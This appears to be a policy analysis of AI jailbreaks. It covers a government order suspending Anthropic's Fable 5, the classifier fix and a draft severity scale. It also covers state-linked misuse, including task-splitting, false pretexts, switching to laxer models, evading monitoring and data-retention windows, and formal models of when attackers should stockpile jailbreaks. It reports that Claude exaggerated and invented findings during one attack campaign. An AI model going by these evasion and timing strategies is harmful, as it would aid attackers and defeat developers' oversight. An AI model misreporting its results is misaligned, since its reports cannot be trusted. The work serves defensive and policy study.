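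The government published much less. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei refused, according to The Executive Brief. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Sacks wrote that he hoped Fable would return to general release after a repair. Anthropic's officials told the administration that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Both accounts could be true, because a company that sees no flaw has little reason to withdraw its product. The Executive Brief also relays an unconfirmed report, from the news site Semafor, of suspected use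 by a group linked to China. If officials had that in mind, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not have answered their concern.

The evidence favours Anthropic on what the Amazon researchers obtained, although most of it comes from the company or from a reviewer it chose. It is weaker on what they could have obtained, because known and planted flaws are a poor test of a model's limits. Haiku could match Fable on those flaws, but that doesn't show whether the same bypass would have helped Fable find one that only an expert could find. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so an official with a day to decide could reasonably have worried that the bypass would unlock more than the researchers had obtained.

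By the end of the month there was less reason to worry. After more than two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. On this evidence, a pause of a few days is much easier to defend than a pause of 18 days.

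Anthropic also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Tests of GPT-5.5 support this warning. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of that model in the spring, but no export controls followed. By contrast, no tester, including the institute, had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the time of the order. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, which also supports the warning.

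### What a jailbreak is worth when another model will do

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests a way to value any jailbreak. A rational attacker would pay no more for it than equally good help would cost elsewhere. Based on FAR.AI's costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a jailbreak of Fable is therefore worth at most a few hundred dollars for a task that Grok 4.5 can do as well, even if an expert spent months finding it. It is worth much more for tasks that only Fable can do.

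Software exploits don't have substitutes of this kind, because their value depends on what the target uses. A spy who wants the messages on a particular iPhone gains nothing from an exploit for some other phone, however cheap. The value of a jailbreak depends instead on how far the model is ahead of the alternatives.

A stored jailbreak can therefore become worthless, even if nobody else finds it and the developer changes nothing, if another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The exploit lifetimes that RAND measured do not account for this kind of loss. In April, Anthropic expected competitors to match its Mythos Preview model within six to eighteen months, which gives a rough idea of how long a jailbreak's advantage might last.

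The availability of the same help from other models is a less convincing reason to leave a jailbreak unrepaired. Every developer could make that argument, and the weakest safeguards in the industry would then set the standard for all of them. Two models that both complete a short test may also differ greatly in how well they manage a long operation.

### The repair and its price

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had it ready within 18 days of the order, while Microsoft took 53 days to produce its first SharePoint patches. But the classifier does not remove the behaviour from the model. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and 100 attempts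 would produce about 99 blocked requests that its monitoring could detect. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in the Amazon report, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier would block a different one.

In return, Fable 5 now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, low-risk dual uses such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses. The benign group, which the classifiers are not supposed to block, includes debugging and fixing simple flaws.

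Harmful requests are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. Anthropic has not said how much its own rate of false alarms rose.

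When a user is blocked, Anthropic notifies them and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, so they still get an answer. This happened to the Resilient Cyber newsletter's writer, who was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks. The weaker model may do just as well for a programmer with a simple bug, but the switch matters more to a defender who needs Fable's extra skill to find a flaw before an attacker does.

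Software patches can also slow a program down or break a feature, and administrators have to test and install them. But a good patch removes something no legitimate customer wanted, such as a way for strangers to log in to a Cisco network as an administrator without a password. The Amazon researchers had obtained help with finding software flaws. Programmers ask for the same help every day, so a classifier that blocks it more reliably will also block more of their requests. When a patch breaks something, engineers can usually fix it without bringing the vulnerability back. A classifier has to sort each request as allowed or blocked, and attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing in the same words.

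Developers can later loosen a classifier so that it blocks fewer legitimate questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic did this for biology in August. At launch, Anthropic had blocked many legitimate biology questions because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic. Loosening a classifier might also let a jailbreak that had stopped working work again, a risk with no obvious equivalent in patching. Someone with a stockpile would therefore have reason to keep jailbreaks that no longer work.

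### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble in June on the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. It is drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

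Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The help goes well beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who has the technique needs little effort or skill to attack with it |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public or very easy to find |

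They add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is. In IT Brief New Zealand's examples from the two ends of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while help with a harmless database exercise of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

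Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of systems, and the jailbreak would deserve a severe rating. A jailbreak that got a model to find the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

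A CJS rating can therefore go out of date, and somebody has to repeat the assessment as other models improve. The rating also depends heavily on which tools the assessor compares the model with. On Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score at or near zero for capability gain, which would put it at or near the bottom of the scale. That may well be right, but Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which its main defence was that weaker models could do the same. An outside body should choose the comparison, particularly since AI Frontiers reports that developers often contest the severity of testers' findings.

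0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying jailbreaks, measures breadth differently from Anthropic. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores techniques from 0 to 10, with 40% of the score depending on how many developers and models a technique affects. The rest depends on how many subjects the technique works for and how dangerous the answers are. A technique earns nothing on Anthropic's scale just for working on every leading model, because breadth there means the range of attacks. 0DIN's score is more useful to developers deciding whom to warn, and Anthropic's to a government deciding whether one model has made attackers more dangerous.

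Resilient Cyber doubts that any single score will be enough. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Many organisations used those ratings to decide what to patch first, although the basic score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for patching deadlines at federal agencies. A jailbreak rating could mislead in the same way, because the same technique may be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a disaster in an AI agent that controls a company's servers.

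The work has since moved beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

### A universal jailbreak that only one state has

Suppose a foreign intelligence service spends months finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and keeps it secret. The technique would score the maximum of 4 for capability gain if it sped up the work of the service's own hackers. It would also score highly for breadth, and for ease of weaponisation if it worked on the first try. But it would score zero for discoverability, because it took months of specialist work to find. If somebody posted it online, its discoverability score would rise to the maximum and increase the total,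 although the service could do no more with it than before.

The lower total understates what the service itself can do, since the service already has the technique. The score for ease of weaponisation applies to an attacker who has the technique, but the score for discoverability then lowers the total to allow for the chance that the attacker doesn't, which is a mistake when the attacker is a state that has already found it.

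The discretion to raise a rating could correct this, but only if the developer knows that a state has the jailbreak. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for a higher rating: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, it is unlikely to be fixed soon, or it combines with others. Possession by a hostile state is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and Anthropic's example of the most severe kind of jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. An assessor who found a state's technique in Fable's traffic could therefore justify a critical rating. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. That data should also let it look for earlier uses of a newly reported technique, but it would miss a state that last used the technique six weeks earlier.

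More often, the developer would have nothing to rate because it would not know the jailbreak existed. Discretion is hardest to use when a trusted tester reports a technique that took months to find. The technique scores zero for discoverability because the tester keeps it confidential, and the assessor has no evidence that anyone else has it. The chance that a state has also found it depends on the rediscovery rate. Nobody has measured that rate for jailbreaks, though RAND and Herr et al. have measured it for software flaws.

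Assessors could deal with this by giving each jailbreak a second rating that excludes discoverability and assumes a capable attacker already has the technique. Developers could use the ordinary rating to plan for criminals and the second to decide how quickly to fix a universal jailbreak. The second rating would make more jailbreaks look urgent, and hurried fixes would probably cause more false refusals.

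### Why governments don't withdraw software over a zero-day

The order against Anthropic was very different from the usual response to a software flaw. When attackers were using the Cisco flaw, CISA told federal agencies to install the patch. During the SharePoint attacks, it advised some owners to take their servers offline. Neither measure stopped the maker from supplying its product, even though attackers were already inside networks. In Fable's case, the public evidence was a research report and one unconfirmed account of misuse.

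Part of the explanation is practical. Microsoft cannot switch off copies of SharePoint that run on its customers' own servers, and hospitals and companies would come to a halt if a government withdrew Windows. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. Customers had used it for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8, although the shutdown may have interrupted services at companies that had already built it into their tools.

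Withdrawing a jailbroken model is also easier to justify than withdrawing flawed software. Organisations that run SharePoint can protect themselves by installing the patch or disconnecting the server, but the victims of a jailbroken model are usually not its users and have nothing to update. If a model did give its users a dangerous ability they could get nowhere else, and the developer had no quick fix, suspending it would be reasonable.

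The June order was poorly suited to that purpose. It applied to people by nationality, although an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. It covered everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. It also took Mythos 5 away from trusted defenders for two weeks, although the reported problem was a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead define which technical characteristics concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer.

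Withdrawals could also change what people do with jailbreaks. A company might get a competitor's product taken off the market for weeks by reporting one, and a tester who only wants the flaw fixed might hesitate to tell the government. A hostile state could publish a minor jailbreak from its stockpile to try to deprive American defenders of a useful model. That would work only if the government was likely to repeat what it did in June, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether it would. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating leading AI models but did not publish it.

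## What a state-backed group did with a jailbreak: the Claude espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that was using its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group got past Claude's safeguards and used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, to target about 30 organisations, and it broke into a handful of them.

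### How the campaign worked

Human operators chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Their software then divided each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used ordinary open-source security tools.

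Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours taking data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the shorter human times match the shorter Claude times, and the longer match the longer, people account for about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. They probably spent most of their effort on other things, such as choosing targets and checking results. They had to check because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

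The group's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders don't know how long the method worked. The group also seems to have given other teams its access to some victims' networks, and banning its Claude accounts would not have ended those intrusions.

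### What outside researchers doubted

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had overstated the model's independence. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some suspected a marketing exercise, and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers similar objections. Anthropic made these objections hard to answer by publishing none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let other companies look for the same attackers.

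The 80% to 90% figure also depends on what counts as work. One human decision can set off thousands of requests, so counting requests makes the human share look tiny. Including the weeks or months people spent building the attack software would make that share larger.

The broader claim that a model can run most of an attack has since become much easier to believe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports the same way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a case in which the attackers' tools were fast at the expense of stealth and left noisy traces.

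### Why the group had little reason to save its method

GTG-1002 used its jailbreak thousands of times instead of hoarding it. Anthropic, which could read every request, banned the group's accounts and used what it learned to improve its classifiers.

But the group relied on a false pretext, and attackers can easily invent another. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described people using cover stories to get help that Google's Gemini model would otherwise have blocked. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that groups linked to China and North Korea were still doing so the following spring. The 2025 campaign is therefore weak evidence about what the same group would do with a universal jailbreak that had taken its specialists months to find.

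In another case, Anthropic reports that a Chinese AI company searched for jailbreaks by sending Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to make it reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, but the company immediately used the techniques that worked in a larger operation to collect training data for its own model. Although the company was well resourced, it had no reason to stockpile the techniques, because it needed a huge number of answers and would have gained nothing by waiting. A spy who needs one answer on a particular day might benefit from holding a technique back.

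### State-linked cases from 2026

The most extensive espionage case in Anthropic's September account involves a Russian-speaking operator whose activity fits that of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The group's tools included DarkSword, the iPhone kit that appeared on GitHub in March.

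A second group, in the Chinese city of Changsha, used Claude to look for software flaws around the clock. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but does not say that a government ran it. Two of the operators were undergraduates. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group tested exploits in its own laboratory and added those that worked to a private collection.

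This group stockpiled exploits rather than jailbreaks. That makes sense, because a ban ends its access to Claude but leaves it with the exploits it has already built. Similarly, by the time Anthropic banned the accounts of a weapons group in northern Yemen, that group had built a set of simulation tools that could run without Claude. Claude's safeguards had blocked many of its requests but not all, and it got help with guidance software for a rocket, which it test-fired, apparently without success.

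Attackers with a working jailbreak may often do the same, and use it quickly to make things that will outlast it.

Google's cases include APT45, a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. OpenAI's 2026 cases are less useful here because many concern propaganda and scams, which may not require a jailbreak.

### What a developer can see

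Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 campaign step by step because it receives every request to Claude, including the failed ones. Microsoft could not watch attackers send commands to SharePoint servers that its customers ran. Claude users also cannot tamper with Anthropic's logs, whereas the intruders in the Cisco case tampered with the logs of their victims.

An AI developer can also link accounts that look innocent on their own. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary work.

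AI companies can search stored traffic again to answer new questions. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped a weapons programme.

Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so when a tester reports a new jailbreak, the company can run the same kind of search and then examine other accounts linked to the ones it finds. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that this retention rule covers business customers and will apply to later models of similar ability. The nearest equivalent in software is the antivirus data that Bilge and Dumitras searched, which recorded files but not what the attackers were trying to do.

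An espionage operation can last much longer than thirty days. If a group used a jailbreak evenly over six months before anyone reported it, the stored data would contain about a sixth of the group's requests. If the group used it for two years, the minimum time that attackers used the Cisco flaw, the data would contain about 4%. Even one request from the thirty days before the report might be enough to expose an account.

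A distinctive technique is fairly easy to find, but the search can also miss a campaign made up of ordinary-looking technical tasks, because no prompt gives it away. The rule does not cover weaker models. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform hid the content of their requests by sending them through a service that kept no data.

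Keeping data also causes problems for honest customers. A hospital or bank may have legal duties that conflict with it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the policy makes its dealings with customers harder. Keeping data longer would catch attackers who are more patient, but it would make those problems worse.

### What an attacker can use instead of a secret jailbreak

Attackers can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by splitting a malicious task into requests that each look harmless. When an Iranian user asked Claude for help with malware and phishing pages, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that Russian-language operators asked for coding help step by step after ChatGPT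 blocked their direct requests. The attacker needs the skill to fit the pieces together, but well-resourced groups usually have people who can.

Some users got around safeguards by turning to a more permissive model. The biology platform's developer built a system that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wanted to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills into its own model, but Fable's safeguards thwarted its attempts. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker, according to Anthropic. Zhipu trains its own AI models, so it could presumably have paid people to search for a Fable jailbreak for months, but it found switching models easier.

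Stolen or disposable accounts make getting caught less damaging to attackers, though they do not get a harmful request past a classifier. Criminals who had stolen one company's access key used it for about three weeks, and their traffic appeared to come from that company. Google found Chinese-linked groups using tools that pool accounts from several AI providers or register new ones automatically. After Anthropic banned the biology platform's accounts in May, its operator was back within days. A ban sets such a group back much less than a patch sets back the owner of a rare exploit.

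Running an open-weight model privately avoids both monitoring and bans. A Chinese military researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a private model alongside Claude and connected the software to the private model. But the best open-weight models are less capable than the best hosted ones. GTG-1002 could presumably have run its campaign on a private model, yet it used an American service whose operator could monitor it, which suggests that it valued Claude's ability more than secrecy.

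That gap may narrow, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to an operation by Alibaba, and warns that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

Even a secret jailbreak of the best-defended model is therefore worth keeping mainly for work that an attacker cannot divide into innocent-looking parts. This may include finding serious flaws in well-defended software, but not writing phishing emails.

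### The users nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from groups that somebody detected, and heavy users are far easier to detect than careful ones. Suppose each harmful request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an investigation. A developer would almost certainly catch a group that sent 10,000 requests, but would have only about a 5% chance of catching one that sent 50. With 20 heavy users and 20 careful ones, the developer would expect to catch all 20 heavy users and one careful one. It would have the same list of 21 cases if only one careful group had existed and it had been caught.

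Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September account are the most notable and novel it has found, and "aren't typical misuse". It also says that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, and that skilled people can make the same work look beneficial.

AI developers do catch some careful users. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who opened temporary accounts, used each for a single session and made one small improvement at a time, but were still found by OpenAI. The case shows that some attackers take such precautions, but not how many others have taken them without being caught.

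Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models in the operations it described. Its safeguards probably helped, since Zhipu gave up on Fable. But Fable was available for only about two months of the period. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute took just a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single requests about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, the institute had extended it to harmful actions over several steps, though not to a complete long attack. A state team could have got at least that far and used the jailbreak sparingly to avoid detection.

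Google wrote in May that attackers had not yet achieved a breakthrough against the core security of leading models. Government testers had been finding universal jailbreaks for years by then, so the skill existed. Attackers may not have needed it because they had substitutes, or some may have had it and avoided detection. Google's observations are consistent with both explanations.

Developers could use tips from outsiders to estimate how much they miss. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. If developers recorded what share of the accounts reported by outsiders their own monitoring had already found, that share would give a rough detection rate, much as Herr and colleagues used duplicate bug reports to estimate rediscovery. The rate would probably be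 too high, because outsiders, like developers, tend to notice the most conspicuous operations.

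## When holding back a jailbreak pays: two models of timing

Researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out when an attacker should use a secret tool and when to save it. A 2014 model covers software exploits, and one from July 2026 covers jailbreaks. In both, the attacker can gain by waiting but may lose the tool in the meantime. The attacker with an exploit waits for a more important occasion to use it, while the attacker with a jailbreak waits for a more capable AI model.

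### Waiting for a more important occasion

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev adapt Axelrod's 1979 model of surprise attacks. They compare the holder of an exploit to a spy agency with a double agent. The agency wants to save the agent's big lie for an important moment, but the enemy may unmask the agent first.

In their model, the stakes vary from year to year. The holder of an exploit knows this year's stakes and how often stakes of each size occur, but not when the stakes will next be high. The best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the exploit only when the stakes reach it.

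Let q be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G the average stake when they do. The exploit's stealth, S, is here the chance that it still works next year if used now, and its persistence, P, is the chance that it still works next year if left unused. The discount factor, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today, typically about 0.9.

The value of the exploit, V, then has two parts. With probability q the holder uses it, gains G, and keeps an exploit worth wSV on average. With probability 1 − q the holder waits and keeps one worth wPV. So

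V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV.

Moving every term with V to the left gives V(1 − wP + qw(P − S)) = qG, and therefore

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S)).

Suppose a fair die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. A holder who uses the exploit only on a 5 or 6 has q = 1/3 and G = 5.5. With w = 0.9, the formula gives these values for three different exploits, with the best policy for each in bold:

| Lowest roll on which the holder uses it | P = 0.9, S = 0.8 | P = 0.9, S = 0.2 | P = 0.5, S = 0.2 |
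|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.50 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | **12.58** | 4.66 | **4.30** |
| 3 | 12.00 | 4.92 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 10.64 | **4.95** | 3.65 |
| 5 | 8.33 | 4.58 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 4.88 | 3.39 | 1.68 |

The holder should be most patient with an exploit that lasts if left alone but probably won't survive use. There is little reason to save an exploit that is likely to survive use, and it is a mistake to save one that will probably fail soon anyway.

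A holder who uses the exploit gains today's stake but reduces the exploit's chance of surviving from P to S, which lowers its expected future value by w(P − S)V. The threshold equals this loss, so the holder should use the exploit whenever the stake is larger. For the exploit with P = 0.9 and S = 0.2, the loss is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.95, or about 3.1, so a roll of 3 is slightly too low to justify using it.

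Waiting yields only 16% more than constant use in that case, because a 6 is not much better than an average roll. The stakes in international crises vary far more, so Axelrod and Iliev represent them with payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The same holder should then wait for a 16 or a 32, which yields 56% more than using the exploit every year. But one time in six, the exploit stops working before the holder has used it.

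When the stakes are constant, the best policy is to use the exploit as soon as possible and keep using it for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who sell stolen credit card details, since a card number is worth about the same in any year.

### What the 2014 model implies for jailbreaks

For a jailbreak of a hosted model, a natural period is the time between one model and its successor. Mozilla's 0DIN programme found that about one in eight of the jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 still worked on Fable 5. With persistence that low, the holder should use a jailbreak on any roll of the ordinary die, even if use is certain to destroy it. With the uneven payoffs, the holder should wait only on the lowest roll.

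0DIN's jailbreaks were already known to at least one outside organisation, and a secret jailbreak may last longer. If use always destroyed it, the holder should save it for the top two faces of the die only if its persistence were above about two thirds. That is more than five times the survival rate of 0DIN's collection.

Axelrod and Iliev also predicted that a growing market for exploits would lead holders to act sooner. When more people search for flaws, rediscovery becomes more common, which reduces persistence and so lowers the threshold for acting. AI tools that search for jailbreaks should have the same effect.

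They also warned defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by the attacks they see when the stakes are low, because the most capable attacker may be waiting.

### Stuxnet and three other cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Axelrod and Iliev treat the United States and Israel as the attackers, though Paulson and Griffin note in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that no government has formally accepted responsibility.

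Stuxnet used four zero-day exploits, so a patch for any of them could have weakened it. If it needed all four, and each had the 87% yearly chance of survival that RAND's median lifetime implies, the worm had about a 57% chance of lasting a year. Its stealth was good, as it damaged centrifuges with short bursts of speed while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it avoided detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran had a weapon. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the attackers did act as soon as they could.

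Later accounts give different dates. *SAMGRID*, a paper on security monitoring, cites reports that Stuxnet was in development from at least 2005, five years before its discovery. *Exploration of Mobile Device Behavior for Mitigating Advanced Persistent Threats (APT)*, a literature review, says it was active for at least three years before anyone found it. If Stuxnet was secretly active for longer, its stealth would be even better and the case for early use stronger. But the 2005 date doesn't show whether the attackers ever held back a finished weapon, since they may have spent those years building it.

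In the second case, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco soon after Stuxnet became public. The attack reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested haste. Axelrod and Iliev infer that Iran's leaders thought it urgent to show that they were not passive. That urgency would justify using even a tool with poor stealth.

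Routine Chinese espionage is harder to explain, because the spies used their tools when little was at stake and targets often caught them. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the spies expected the tools to stop working soon, or thought careless targets would not notice them for years.

In the last case, China stopped exporting rare-earth materials in September 2010 during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. China's hold on the market would probably have lasted for years if it had not cut off exports, and Axelrod and Iliev think it should have waited for a more important dispute.

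These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Nobody measured the stakes, stealth or persistence beforehand, and an analyst who already knows that an attack came early can usually find a reason for the timing.

### Can anyone measure the inputs?

Critics raised this problem as soon as the paper appeared. According to a University of Kent blog post, users have to guess some probabilities and then measure things that cannot be measured. The security researcher Stephan Neuhaus, quoted in Hallam-Baker's *Timing of cyberattacks* (2014), called the model useless in practice because nobody can estimate its inputs robustly.

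That is a good reason not to plan an attack with the formula, but its main lesson doesn't depend on exact inputs. The table shows that a holder who misjudges the best threshold by one step usually loses little. For the exploit with P = 0.9 and S = 0.2, using a threshold of 3 instead of 4 lowers the value by less than 1%.

Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes are poorly defined, and that in a tense political environment every situation looks high-stakes. They also think the model should make tomorrow's stakes depend on today's. Finally, they object that it leaves out what an attacker loses when a victim discovers the attack, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany learned that the United States had reportedly tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

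In their own model, the attacker chooses a date and counts gains minus losses from then on. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should act at once or never. Waiting only makes sense if the gains might rise. To study that case, they let the gains move up or down at random over ten periods and simulated this 10,000 times. The best date was usually the last one when each movement was small, and about the first period when movements were ten times as large.

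This result is a poor guide for a real attacker. Paulson and Griffin picked the best date for each simulation after seeing how the gains had moved, which no attacker can do. In their Stuxnet example, larger movements had the opposite effect and made immediate use the best choice less often.

Their point about losses is more useful and applies to jailbreaks. A state weapons programme that sends questions to a hosted model may reveal to a foreign company what it is working on. That exposure could be a far greater loss than the jailbreak, so the programme would have reason to ask few questions or run a private model.

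### Waiting for a better model

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, gives a reason to wait that has no close equivalent in software. A jailbreak that still works next year may unlock a much more capable model, whereas an iPhone exploit that still works will open the same kind of phone.

The essay's model has two inputs. The half-life, h, is the time in which a jailbreak has a 50% chance of failing, whether because someone else reports it, the developer improves its classifiers, or the jailbreak does not carry over to a new AI model. The doubling time, τ, is how long AI capability takes to double. In the model, each doubling adds an amount equal to the jailbreak's value today, so a jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 now would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two.

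After a wait of Δ months, the chance that the jailbreak still works is 2^(−Δ/h), and its value if it does is 1 + Δ/τ. The expected value is therefore

U = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The attacker should keep waiting while value is growing proportionally faster than the chance of survival is shrinking. Value grows at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ) and survival shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2/h. Setting the two equal gives the best wait:

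Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

A jailbreak with half-life h lasts h/ln 2 on average, so the attacker should wait only if that is longer than one doubling time. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance the jailbreak still works then | Expected value (immediate use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Less than a day | Nearly 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
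| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |

Even in the most favourable of these cases, an attacker who waits is more likely than not to end up with nothing. The average is high only because a jailbreak that survives is worth about four times as much.

The author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks in this way, or at least limiting their use, and concludes that developers may be overestimating their safeguards. The essay offers no direct evidence of this. The author also suggests that many skilled attackers have not bothered with jailbreaks because current models are too weak to help them. These attackers could start once better models arrive, so developers could face a sudden rise in strong attacks even if nobody has been stockpiling jailbreaks.

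### How fast does the value of waiting grow?

The 4.3-month figure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The doubling time was 89 days when measured only from 2024 and 196 days when measured from 2019.

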